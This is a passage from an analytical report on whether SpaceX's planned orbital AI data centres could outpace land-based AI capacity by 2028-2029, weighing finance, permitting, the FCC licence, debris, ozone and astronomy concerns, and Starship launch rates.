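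### Money as another limit

SemiAnalysis made these cuts mainly because revenue at the leading AI companies grew more slowly in the third quarter than the firm had expected, and because lenders and shareholders became more reluctant to pay for data centres. Both mattered more than the delayed 5.8 gigawatts.

Borrowing has become expensive. 李 reports that ten-year US government bonds yield more than 5%, and some specialist data-centre companies pay nearly 15% to borrow without collateral. Companies other than the largest cloud providers are building almost half of new capacity, and most cannot get loans unless a bigger company promises to use the building. The cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre has risen from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion. At that price, filling 50 gigawatts in a year would cost $3 trillion, nearly five times the forecast spending on AI chips in 2027.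 This suggests that much of the new space will open partly empty or fill up later.

A shortage of finance can be mistaken for a shortage of power. A developer who cannot borrow does not order a transformer or build a substation, so the site has no electricity even if the grid could supply it. If the limit on AI in 2029 is slower revenue and more expensive loans, companies will have no reason to move computing into orbit, because they would have to raise money for satellites and launches as well as the same chips.

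### What Terafab would add

SpaceX is planning for a chip shortage anyway. It warned in a filing before its stock-market listing that it was likely to run short of chips, according to *Musk Warns of Likely SpaceX Chip Shortage, Aims to Make GPUs In-House*. Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 Earnings* (2026) quotes Tesla as saying it and SpaceX will need "far more chips than current & future global production can supply". Terafab is meant to fill the gap at a cost of $119 billion. That is more than three-quarters of what Rasgon expected the world's chipmakers to spend on equipment in 2026, although part of Terafab's budget will go on buildings.

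Terafab's target of 100 gigawatts of chips a year is about twice the estimate Musk cited for the whole industry's output in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Terafab as a project of 100 million square feet and more than 10 gigawatts. If the gigawatt figure is the factory's own demand for electricity, SpaceX will have to build one of the largest power plants in the world to run it.

SpaceX has published no schedule for Terafab's output after the planned start of volume production in 2028, and the companies that would run the factory have never made chips. If Terafab reached 5% of its target in 2029, it would supply 5 gigawatts of chips, which would be a remarkable start but still small next to the world's output.

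Terafab could also make orbital computing worthwhile during a general chip shortage, since it would add to what other manufacturers make. But most of Terafab's chips could presumably run on land too, so SpaceX would put them into orbit only if it had run out of powered space on land or if orbit were cheaper.

### A delay or an end to growth

Musk's own figures imply that AI will keep growing on land through 2029. He cited an estimate that builders will complete 33 gigawatts of powered space in 2027. If that yearly amount grows by 15% a year, they will complete 38 gigawatts in 2028 and 44 in 2029. At the low end of both ranges, with 28 gigawatts in 2027 and 10% annual growth, they would still complete 34 gigawatts in 2029, more than all the AI capacity in the world at the end of 2025.

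The estimate doesn't fit another possible reading of Musk's claim, that the total power available to AI grows by 10 to 20% a year. If the world had 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and added 29 in 2026, growth of 15% in that total would add only 9 gigawatts in 2027, not 33.

On the central figures, the world's AI capacity on land would nearly triple, from about 59 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 174 at the end of 2029. Annual growth would slow from nearly 100% in 2026 to 56% in 2027 and 34% in 2029. Many companies would find this painful, and some would have chips in storage for a year or more. Such a shortage would delay AI and make orbit attractive to companies unwilling to wait, but it would not make orbit the only way to scale.

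Growth on land would stop only if yearly additions collapsed. None of the forecasts for 2027 or later comes close to that, and most identifiable causes of delay, such as late transformers, full turbine factories and slow grid studies, ease as suppliers expand. The main exception is refusal by local and state governments, which can turn down a project however much the developer is willing to pay.

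Figures for 2027 and 2028 should show whether AI on land is approaching a limit. The most direct evidence is the amount of new capacity switched on each year. A shortage of power, chips or money could reduce that amount, so data on prices and idle chips are also needed to identify the cause.

| Reading | Shortage that delays growth | Shortage that stops growth | Chips are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
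| Capacity switched on in 2028 | More than in 2027 | Far less than in 2027 | Depends on chip output |
| Chips made in 2027 | Nearly all running by late 2028 | Many still in storage, with more arriving | Running soon after delivery |
| Prices | Powered space is expensive, but suppliers keep adding it | Chips sell at a discount for lack of anywhere to run them | Chips and memory are expensive, and powered space stands empty |
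| The delayed 5.8 gigawatts | Opens late | Developers cancel most of it | Opens, then waits for chips |

If builders complete more than 40 gigawatts of powered space in 2027, Musk's 15-gigawatt shortfall will mostly disappear. If they complete about 33, he will have been right about 2027, and the 2028 figure will matter most. A second year near 33 gigawatts, with chip output up by half and unused chips piling up in warehouses, would be the first real sign that AI on land was reaching a limit. If additions fell while chips and powered buildings both sat unused, the most likely explanation would be that customers or lenders had lost interest, in which case there would be no need for computing in orbit either.

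## Are permits easier to get in orbit than on land?

Permits are the second of the two obstacles Musk named in August. They are harder to dismiss than the shortage of power because a developer cannot get past a refusal by paying more. The FCC granted SpaceX its main permit for orbit, the Starmind license, on 25 November 2026, less than ten months after the company applied.

### How data centres get approval on land

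No single American agency approves data centres. The developer usually starts with the city or county, which controls zoning. If the land is already zoned for industry, local officials may be able to approve the plans without a vote. Otherwise elected officials have to rezone the land or grant a special permit, normally after hearings where neighbours can object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills. A state agency usually issues the air permit for turbines, engines and backup generators. Federal agencies become involved mainly when a project affects wetlands, uses federal land or needs an interstate pipeline.

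Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of US projects that stalled or failed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in roughly the next three months, about three-quarters of it in delayed projects. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, counted only cancellations. It found at least 25 in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, in projects that would have drawn a total of 4.7 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expects US builders to complete about 35 gigawatts in 2027 alone, so cancellations on that scale would slow growth but not come close to stopping it.

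Some local governments have temporarily stopped considering applications for data centres. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a 180-day moratorium the same year. Officials often use the pause to write zoning rules for them, so a moratorium can end with stricter conditions instead of a permanent ban.

A refusal can also move a project without ending it. Tucson's city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large proposed campus. The developer then pursued a version on the same land that would stay under county jurisdiction and not use the city's water. xAI did something similar when it built its power plant in Mississippi after trouble with permits in Tennessee.

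The federal government is trying to speed up permitting on land. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. The order cannot force a county to rezone land, but local zoning boards have much less power over federal land.

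State politics could delay or block more capacity than any county could. SemiAnalysis moved 5.8 gigawatts to later dates after the November midterms, which is more than Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in all of 2025. A developer can avoid a hostile county by building in a neighboring one, but avoiding a hostile state may mean giving up a good site near a pipeline. Even so, permit refusals would have to spread to nearly every state and to other countries to make orbit the only way to scale in 2029.

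### What the FCC approved

The FCC licenses satellites because they use radio frequencies, which other operators also want. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and five days later the FCC (2026) gave the public until 6 March to comment. Scientific American pointed out that the application said little about the satellites' size, exact orbits or cost. On land, a county board would probably postpone its decision if a developer hadn't yet decided the size of the building.

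The licence covers six groups of orbits at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. The deadlines listed in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) allow SpaceX to start slowly, then require an enormous increase in pace.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in orbit | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
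| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. The company must, however, report twice a year how many it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service.

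SpaceX did not have to post a bond, either. Satellite operators forfeit this bond if they fail to deploy, which discourages companies from claiming frequencies they will never use. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) explains that new FCC rules require no bond for systems outside a "processing round", in which the agency considers competing applications together. The FCC had proposed to rewrite its rules on bonds and processing rounds as part of what it called a "licensing assembly line".

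The approval is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX will build the constellation. The FCC said that the commercial viability of orbital data centres was not for it to judge, and SpaceX loses no deposit if the idea fails. The deadlines do not count against Musk's timetable either, because they are only the latest permissible dates. SpaceX can still launch its first satellite in 2027, as he has promised.

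### The objections from Amazon and Viasat

Viasat and Amazon's satellite unit, Amazon Leo, each petitioned the FCC to reject the application. Both compete with SpaceX's Starlink, so they had a commercial reason to object, though their arguments may still be valid.

Amazon argued that the plan was speculative and that SpaceX was unlikely to carry it out. It also argued that so many satellites would form a "wall" in the way of other companies' rockets. SpaceX replied that the plan could hardly be both imaginary and a threat to competition. But the two complaints are compatible, because a company could discourage rivals by holding a licence for a million satellites and launching only a few thousand. SpaceX also said that it had not asked for exclusive use of any orbit, that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting launch times, and that it had moved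 some out of the way of Amazon's rockets.

Viasat's main technical objection concerned radio interference. Viasat assumed that all the satellites would transmit continuously in the Ka band, a range of frequencies that many communications satellites use. SpaceX said the satellites would normally use lasers to send data to one another and to Starlink, and would use radio only as a temporary backup. It also agreed to accept interference from the band's primary users and not to interfere with them. If the satellites work that way, Viasat's estimate of the interference was far too high.

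On 11 March, five days after the petitions were due and before the FCC had ruled on them, its chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised Amazon on X. He wrote that the company should worry about its own launch deadline, which it would miss by about 1,000 satellites, instead of filing petitions against others. The FCC later denied the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. It rejected the complaint that the plan was speculative because it did not consider commercial viability its concern. However, it stopped well short of accepting everything SpaceX had proposed on debris.

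### Debris above 600 kilometres

According to Canales, who used to work for Viasat, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres. Nearly all of Starmind would fly higher. In the sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC in March, the lowest satellites are at 686 kilometres.

The limit makes sense because the thin air at those heights drags debris down. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris, including failed satellites, usually falls back to Earth within several years from below 600 kilometres. At 800 kilometres it can take centuries, and above 1,000 kilometres it can take a thousand years or more.

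SpaceX's main answer to concerns about crowding was that its satellites would occupy a tiny fraction of the available volume. The Center for Space Environmentalism called this the "volume" fallacy in its reply to the FCC. Volume is a poor measure of the danger because satellites sweep through a lot of space as they move. The lowest group in SpaceX's layout has 249,750 satellites in a band 32 kilometres deep, all within about 30 degrees of the equator. They would be tens of kilometres apart on average, but each would travel at 7.5 kilometres per second.

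If one of them failed and drifted through the band, with the others spread at random along their orbits, another satellite would pass within a kilometre of it about 17 times a day. If none of the others steered away, and two satellites collided whenever their centres came within 10 metres, the failed one would hit another about every 20 months. For larger satellites that collided within 20 metres, the interval would be about five months.

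Working satellites can steer to avoid collisions, and SpaceX's have a good record of doing so. The company publishes their predicted positions about once an hour, and said in March that one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. At that rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. But the count excludes failed satellites that have already burned up. Dead satellites burn up fairly soon at Starlink's low altitudes, but would accumulate in higher orbits.

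A collision can produce thousands of fragments, many too small for radar to track, and each can destroy another satellite. If fragments cause new collisions faster than air drag removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even without new launches. This is called the Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. Several companies plan large fleets, so the risk depends on the total number of satellites, not just SpaceX's. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres.

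SpaceX plans to release its satellites at a low altitude, check them there and raise only the healthy ones. It told the FCC that it would calculate collision risks in detail once it had settled the design and chosen the orbits. The agency therefore had no finished analysis of collision risks in the higher orbits, where failed satellites and debris stay up longest.

The FCC has also delayed approval of high orbits for Starlink. SatNews (2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency allowed 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on 14,988 others, mainly those meant to fly above 600 kilometres. SpaceX had applied for the whole group in 2020. If approval of the high Starmind orbits takes as long, SpaceX will not have permission to use them by 2029.

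SpaceX could start below 600 kilometres, but its satellites would lose some sunlight. At 550 kilometres, even a sun-synchronous satellite that follows the line between day and night enters the Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months of the year, and at worst spends a little over a fifth of each orbit in the dark. SpaceX's satellites would also share the region with most of Starlink and other satellites that need to stay low.

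### Pollution from launches and re-entries

Satellites that do come down burn up in the atmosphere. If a million satellites each lasted five years, about 200,000 would re-enter every year, or nearly 550 a day. At 575 kilograms each, the weight of a recent Starlink satellite, they would bring down 115,000 tons of material a year. NASA estimates that 44 tons of natural material arrive from space each day, or about 16,000 tons a year. Satellites carrying data-centre equipment would probably be heavier than a Starlink. Satellites also contain much more aluminium than meteoroids.

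Burning aluminium forms tiny particles of aluminium oxide, which can help chlorine destroy ozone. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (Ferreira et al., 2024) used a simulation to estimate that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of the oxide. At the same proportion, a million Starlink-sized satellites replaced every five years would release nearly 14,000 tons a year. The paper projected 360 tons a year for the constellations companies were planning at the time, and Ferreira and colleagues were already worried about that amount. Nobody knows how much ozone the larger amount would destroy, because scientists still understand the chemistry poorly.

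SpaceX acknowledged the gaps in the science. It said it would start with far fewer satellites than the licence allows, measure the effects and adjust before expanding. It also offered to time some re-entries so that scientists could observe them. This is a sensible way to learn how satellites burn, but it is less useful for protecting ozone, because the particles could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, according to an estimate by Ferreira and colleagues. SpaceX could complete the constellation by 2040, before the full effect of its first satellites can be seen.

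SpaceX also asked to leave dead satellites in high orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC deferred that request too. Both methods would avoid burning the satellites up in the atmosphere, but a high Earth orbit leaves the debris for later generations. Sending a satellite from an altitude of 950 kilometres into orbit around the Sun takes more than ten times the change in speed needed to bring it down, so it needs much more fuel.

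Rockets pollute as well. Starship burns methane, which leaves soot and water vapour high in the atmosphere, where they last longer than near the ground. SpaceX argues that reusing the whole rocket reduces manufacturing and emissions per ton launched. That is probably true, but total emissions would still rise if flights increased from a few a year to thousands.

The FCC did no environmental review of any of this. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires such reviews, exempts decisions whose effects fall "entirely outside" US jurisdiction, and SpaceX argued that the exemption covers operating a satellite and bringing it down. The FCC held that effects on the environment were outside its jurisdiction. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the legal group Earthjustice criticised the agency for failing to consider these effects.

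Opponents could dispute the word "entirely", because particles from re-entries would also drift through the air over the United States. But SpaceX pointed out that a federal appeals court had upheld the FCC on similar questions, so a challenge on environmental grounds may be unlikely to succeed.

### What astronomers would lose

The American Astronomical Society, whose members would have to observe through the constellation, said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. Under SpaceX's March layout, an average place on Earth would have about 58,000 of the satellites above its horizon at any time, compared with the fewer than 5,000 stars that a person with good eyesight can see at once under a dark sky.

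Most of the satellites would be too faint to see without a telescope if SpaceX meets its brightness target. The company is aiming for magnitude 7, on a scale where higher numbers are fainter and the naked eye can see to about 6. It plans to shade the satellites and tilt their panels and radiators so that they reflect less sunlight towards the ground. Astronomers had recommended the same target, but for much smaller fleets.

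A satellite at magnitude 7 is still very bright to a large telescope. In a single exposure, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can record objects more than six million times fainter, at about magnitude 24. Each satellite that crosses the picture leaves a streak. Half of Starmind's satellites would stay close to the line between day and night, so they would pass overhead around dusk and dawn, when astronomers search for asteroids in the direction of the Sun.

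The proposed satellites would also interfere with telescopes in space, since many of those telescopes orbit below them. Borlaff, Marcum and Howell (2025), in *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy*, simulated a sky with 560,000 satellites, a little over half of Starmind's maximum. They found that at least a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's pictures would contain a satellite trail. For three other telescopes, one in orbit and two still planned, the share was more than 96%.

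Data-centre satellites would also interfere with infrared telescopes more than Starlink does, because they have to radiate so much waste heat. Shading a radiator from the Sun does not stop it glowing in the infrared. SpaceX told the FCC that no widely accepted limits exist for this kind of light and offered to help write some. The society also worried about radio noise from so many transmitters, but that matters less if the satellites do use radio only as a backup.

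SpaceX said the FCC had no authority to regulate brightness, and the FCC agreed that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The society replied that no other licensing agency can consider these effects. If both claims are right, SpaceX's target of magnitude 7 is a voluntary promise, and astronomers have no regulator to turn to if the company misses it.

### One regulator instead of many

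SpaceX got a licence for orbit more easily than it could have got approval for the same computing capacity on land. One federal agency approved a million satellites before SpaceX had finished designing them. This was easier partly because the people the satellites would harm are spread around the world and have no local council to protect them. The approval also came from an administration that wants orbital computing to succeed, and a later one could be stricter.

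The advantage shrinks as the constellation grows. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of computing, SpaceX would need 10,000 of them for a single gigawatt, almost as many as it operates today. A constellation that size might fit below 600 kilometres. But to match the 33 to 50 gigawatts that forecasters expect builders to add on land in 2027, SpaceX would have to launch 330,000 to 500,000 such satellites in a year. It would almost certainly need the higher orbits, for which it still needs approval of its debris plan.

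Launches also need permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rockets, and federal agencies carry out environmental reviews of launch sites, where neighbours can complain about noise and closed beaches. Canales calculates that existing approvals and clearances cover about 145 Starship flights a year, while SpaceX says its 100-gigawatt goal will take thousands. Moving data centres into orbit therefore brings back some of the local opposition Musk hopes to escape, but at a handful of launch sites instead of many building sites.

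Relying on so few permissions is also riskier. Tucson's rejection of Project Blue didn't stop builders elsewhere, but when a Falcon 9 upper stage failed in July 2024, the FAA grounded the rocket for two weeks. A serious collision among the Starmind satellites could lead the FCC to stop further deployment for much longer, and SpaceX could not avoid that decision by moving the project, as a developer on land can.

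## Can Starship launch enough satellites by 2029?

SpaceX has a licence for a million satellites, but its Falcon rockets are too small to lift them, so Musk's timetable depends on Starship. Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026 and still flies only once every six to nine weeks.

### Starship's record so far

Starship has two stages. The booster, called Super Heavy, lifts the rocket through the thickest part of the atmosphere. The upper stage, usually called the ship, carries the satellites into orbit. SpaceX wants both stages to fly back to the launch tower so that it can catch them with the tower's two long arms, then refuel and relaunch them.

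SpaceX has launched Starship 15 times since April 2023. Five flights failed, none since May 2025. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026) describes Flight 14, on 28 September, as the first to reach orbit after 13 suborbital tests. One of the ship's engines shut down early, and SpaceX cut the mission from six orbits to fewer than two. The ship still released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, totaling about 44 tons, before splashing down north of Hawaii. They were the first working satellites Starship had put into orbit.

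Flight 15 carried another 26 on 13 November. SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages but diverted the booster to a splashdown offshore (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*). The tower caught the ship when it returned to Texas after 22.5 hours in flight. SpaceX had never tried to catch a ship before, and a ship is harder to catch than a booster because it comes down much faster and from much higher (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

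SpaceX has made less progress with reuse than with recovery. According to Marcia Smith's *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026), it caught boosters on Flights 5, 7 and 8. It flew two of them again, one after 131 days and the other after 221. Those were older models, and SpaceX has recovered none of the four boosters it has flown of the current model. Two of the four hit the water at high speed. No ship has flown twice.

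Flight 16, planned for 16 December at the earliest, should repeat Flight 15. On the October earnings call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company hoped to fly a ship a second time and transfer fuel between two ships in orbit in early 2027. 金融界 reported that the first Starmind satellites would also go up in 2027. SpaceX's earlier prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for its first AI satellites, according to Fortune (2026). In the prospectus, SpaceX also expected Starship to start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026, which it did.

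SpaceX launches more often than anyone else. It made 165 orbital launches in 2025, all with Falcon rockets, and on 1 October 2026 it launched three Falcons from three sites within 13 hours. Starship flew five times in 2025 and will reach five flights in 2026 if Flight 16 launches on schedule.

### How many launches a gigawatt takes

Suppose each satellite runs 120 kilowatts of computing, about as much as one large rack of AI chips uses. A gigawatt would then take about 8,300 satellites, three-quarters as many as SpaceX now has in orbit. Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take about 833,000 satellites a year.

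In February, Musk assumed 100 kilowatts per ton and 10,000 flights a year. To launch 100 gigawatts a year on those assumptions, each flight would have to carry 10 megawatts, which would weigh 100 tons and amount to about 83 satellites of 1.2 tons each. SpaceX has told investors, less precisely, that 100 gigawatts a year would require thousands of launches a year.

A Starship payload of 100 tons seems achievable. According to the investor Tunguz, SpaceX expects to carry that much to low orbit when it reuses both stages. Starship has carried less than half of that so far, although Musk said Flight 14 was only about half full.

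The 1.2 tons per satellite will be harder to achieve. Starlink V3 satellites weigh about 1.7 tons each, and if 26 of them are half a load, a full load is about 52. To fit 83 data-centre satellites, SpaceX would have to make each one lighter than a V3 and probably more compact when folded, even though each satellite has to power and cool a rack of chips. A 72-chip Nvidia rack built for the ground weighs about 1.4 tons by itself. SpaceX can leave out the heavy frame, but it has to add solar panels and radiators.

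The Starlink satellite in Google's cost estimate has a more cautious ratio, about 49 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 2.5 tons, and one flight could carry about 40 of them.

The table shows how much computing Starship could lift in a year if every flight carried 100 tons of data-centre satellites and nothing else.

| Flights a year | Basis for that number | At Musk's 100 kW per ton | At Starlink's 49 kW per ton |
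|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Starship in 2026, with Flight 16 | 0.05 GW | 0.02 GW |
| 25 | Present limit in Texas | 0.25 GW | 0.12 GW |
| 145 | Approved or cleared in Texas and Florida | 1.45 GW | 0.7 GW |
| 576 | The same, plus SpaceX's proposed increase in Texas | 5.8 GW | 2.8 GW |
| 10,000 | Musk's target for 2030 | 100 GW | 49 GW |

Even if Musk's assumption about weight is correct, the 145 flights would launch about a seventh as much capacity as the 10 gigawatts that SpaceX says it could add on land in 2027.

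Starmind would also have to share Starship with Starlink and NASA. Musk told investors in October that Starlink could grow to about 100,000 satellites and 100 times its present bandwidth within roughly three years. At 52 satellites a flight, that would take about 1,900 flights, or more than 600 a year. NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon in Starship, and estimates of the refuelling flights needed for one landing range from six to 22.

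### Permission to fly

The total of 145 flights combines sites at different stages of approval. Only Starbase in Texas has launched Starship, and the FAA currently allows 25 launches a year there. SpaceX has applied for a licence to launch up to 76 times a year from pad 37 at Cape Canaveral, Bower (2026) reported in October in *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida*. The other 44 flights would leave from pad 39A at NASA's nearby Kennedy Space Center.

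The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) describes SpaceX's proposal to increase launches from Starbase, Texas, to 100 a year, then to 456 "within several years". In the second phase, SpaceX would launch only from Monday to Friday, nearly twice each working day, and could bring as many as 912 stages back to Starbase each year. The FAA assumes that half of the launches and landings would take place between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Any further increase would need another review.

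The FAA is still asking the public what that review should study, and it extended the comment deadline to 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). It will then publish a draft and ask for comments again. Federal law gives agencies two years for a review of this kind and allows extensions, so a decision could come as late as October 2028 even without an extension.

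The limits could affect SpaceX much sooner than that. Musk said in October that Starship would fly weekly at some point in the first half of 2027 and twice a week in the second half. If weekly flights began in April, Starship would fly about 65 times that year. Only 25 of those launches would be allowed from Texas, so SpaceX would have to launch about 40 from Florida, where Starship has never flown, or get the Texas limit raised within months.

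The notice also gives the rockets' headings out of Texas, which range from 40 to 115 degrees clockwise from north, or roughly northeast to east-southeast. From Starbase's latitude, a rocket on those headings can directly reach orbits tilted at up to about 55 degrees to the equator. Sun-synchronous orbits, which pass close to the poles, are tilted at about 98 degrees. A rocket can change direction on the way up, but this uses a lot of fuel and so reduces the load. Starbase is therefore well placed to launch the half of Starmind that would circle near the equator and pass through the Earth's shadow. The half in near-constant sunlight would probably have to launch from somewhere else, and Starship would carry less on each of those flights because it would get no help from the Earth's rotation.

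A proposed FAA rule may make launches easier to approve. The astronomer Kelsey Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, criticises the rule, which would let the agency waive requirements of 13 federal laws, including the law that requires the Texas review, when it licenses launches. If the FAA adopts the rule and uses it for Starship, approval could stop being the main limit by 2028.

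Even the government's forecasts fall well short of Musk's. In July the Department of Transportation cited an FAA forecast of at most 507 licensed launches and re-entries in 2036, up from 204 in 2025. Less than a month later the department and the FAA said they expected 10,000 a year by 2035, and Johnson could find no explanation for the difference. If each Starship flight counts as one launch and one re-entry, 10,000 operations would be 5,000 flights for all companies. Musk wants SpaceX alone to make twice that many by 2030. The national space transportation policy calls for US launch sites to be ready for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, which would be about 500 Starship flights.

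### Pads and fuel

In the long term, SpaceX plans to launch from a new spaceport in the marshes of Louisiana. *SpaceX to build world's largest spaceport in Louisiana* (Szondy, 2026) puts its cost at $100 billion and its capacity at more than 10,000 launches a year. Musk said on the October call that it might eventually have 20 or more towers, but he gave no date. With 20 towers and 10,000 flights a year, each tower would have to launch every 17.5 hours, and it might also have to catch both stages after each flight. *'Spaceport Of The Future'* (Srinivas, 2026) reports that production at the site should start in 2027. Building so many towers on marshland by 2029 would be extraordinarily fast, and the site also needs its own federal approvals.

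Fuel is unlikely to be the main limit before 2030. A full Starship holds roughly 5,000 tons of propellant, about 1,100 of methane and the rest liquid oxygen. At 145 flights a year, SpaceX would need about 160,000 tons of methane, which the American gas industry could easily supply. Getting the propellant to the pad is harder, since filling one Starship by truck would take about 250 loads of 20 tons each.

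At 10,000 flights a year, SpaceX would need 11 million tons of methane, about a third of what the Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana, one of the world's largest gas exporters, can ship annually. It would also need 39 million tons of liquid oxygen. Separating oxygen from the air and liquefying it takes about half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, so the oxygen plants would draw more than two gigawatts continuously. That is small compared with the 100 gigawatts of computing SpaceX would launch each year, but the company would have to build the power plants to supply it on land. TechSpot's *SpaceX will build a $100 billion Starbase in Louisiana* (2026) says that the new spaceport will produce its own propellant and power and have a deep-water port.

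### Turning the rocket around

How many rockets SpaceX needs depends on how quickly it can prepare each one to fly again. At 131 days between flights, its fastest turnaround so far for a Starship booster, SpaceX would need about 37 boosters to launch twice a week. At nine days, about its fastest for a Falcon 9 booster, it would need three. The same arithmetic would apply to ships, but SpaceX has not yet reflown one. Until it does, each launch uses up a new ship, so two launches a week would take 104 ships a year, compared with the four SpaceX has launched so far in 2026.

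Musk expects Starship to need some refurbishment after its first reused flights and then none, so that it could land and take off again like an airliner. The ship is harder to turn around quickly than the booster because it returns at orbital speed, and SpaceX may have to inspect or replace heat-shield tiles after each flight. NASA had the same problem with the Space Shuttle, an earlier reusable spacecraft. In the early 1970s NASA planned about 50 Shuttle flights a year, but the most it flew in a year was nine, in 1985.

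The Shuttle is a pessimistic comparison. NASA had only four orbiters at a time, and every flight carried astronauts, which made it much harder to experiment. SpaceX can lose an empty ship, change the design and try again a month or two later. But frequent launches require a much lower failure rate. With nine flights a day and a 99% success rate, about as good as the Falcons', SpaceX would lose a flight roughly every 11 days. If the FAA grounded the rocket for two weeks each time, as it did with Falcon 9 in July 2024, Starship would be grounded more than half the time.

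### How fast launch rates have risen before

SpaceX first flew Falcon 9 in 2010, first landed one of its boosters in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Its Falcon rockets made six flights in 2014, 26 in 2020, 61 in 2022, 96 in 2023 and 165 in 2025. Flights grew by an average of about 45% a year from 2020 to 2025, and grew fastest in 2022, when they almost doubled from 31 the year before.

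If Starship's flights grew by 45% a year from five in 2026, it would make about 15 in 2029, enough for at most 0.15 gigawatts. If they doubled every year, it would make 40, enough for at most 0.4 gigawatts. SpaceX's October plan implies much faster growth, to about 65 flights in 2027. The Falcon rockets took eight years to make a similar increase, from six flights a year to 61.

SpaceX has good reasons to expect Starship's launch rate to grow faster than Falcon's did. Each Falcon 9 launch uses up a new upper stage, so the factory had to build 165 of them in 2025, but SpaceX hopes to reuse both stages of Starship. The company also already knows how to recover boosters, which it had to learn while flying Falcon. In its early years Falcon 9 often had to wait for customers to finish their satellites, but SpaceX can fill as many Starships as it likes with Starlinks. Musk said that the 26 satellites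 on Flight 14 added as much bandwidth as ten Falcon 9 launches, so each extra Starship flight is very valuable to SpaceX even if the company never launches a data centre.

Starship also carries so much per flight that SpaceX needs relatively few flights to transform its business. At 100 tons each, 25 flights would lift 2,500 tons, as much as all its Falcon rockets lift in a year.

SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019 and now, seven and a half years later, has about 11,000 in orbit. With 145 Starship flights a year carrying 83 satellites each, it could launch about 12,000 in a single year, but it would also have to build them that fast.

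However, SpaceX has lowered its expectations from the daily flights that Musk forecast in August to two a week in late 2027, though he said in October that the rate might rise further by the end of that year.

### Could orbit overtake land in 2028?

On 31 October Musk predicted that by the end of 2028 more AI capacity would be added each month in orbit than on land. If builders on land added only as much in December 2028 as in an average month of 2027, they would add 2.75 gigawatts that month by the estimate Musk cited, which was 33 gigawatts for 2027. By SemiAnalysis's forecast of 50 gigawatts for 2027, they would add about 4.2.

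At 10 megawatts a flight, SpaceX would have to launch about 275 Starships that month, or nine a day, to match the lower figure. They would carry some 23,000 satellites. Matching the higher figure would take more than 13 flights a day. If the satellites had Starlink's ratio of power to weight, both flight rates would roughly double. Starship would have to fly almost three times a day just to match the 10 gigawatts a year that SpaceX itself plans to add on land.

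Two flights a week at the end of 2027 is about nine a month. Reaching 275 a month would take a thirtyfold increase in one year. No orbital rocket already flying every week has come close to that rate of increase.

Lighter satellites and a bigger rocket would let SpaceX launch more computing per flight. The company is developing a larger Starship, and Google's researchers assumed 200 tons per flight. If SpaceX doubled both the load and the computing per ton, each flight would carry 40 megawatts. All 576 flights in the table would then lift about 23 gigawatts a year, still less than the 33 gigawatts expected on land in 2027. Reaching that total would require both improvements, permission to make the flights and no other customers for the rocket. The October forecast is therefore very unlikely to come true unless construction on land collapses.

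The outlook for 2029 is better, but only for a much smaller business. If Starship reaches two flights a week by the end of 2027 and its launch rate then doubles each year, as the Falcons' did in their best recent year, it would make about 300 flights in 2029. If every flight carried Starmind satellites with as much power per kilogram as Musk hopes, they would add 3 gigawatts. If half of the flights went to Starlink and NASA, and the satellites had no more power per kilogram than a recent Starlink, the total would be about 0.7 gigawatts.

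## Can a satellite power, cool and protect AI chips?

How much computing Starship can launch depends on how much fits into each ton of satellite, and SpaceX's AI1 design includes specific figures to check. A satellite like this is physically possible, but it is hard to build one as light as SpaceX promises and keep its chips running for years without repairs.

### The AI1 satellite and its computer
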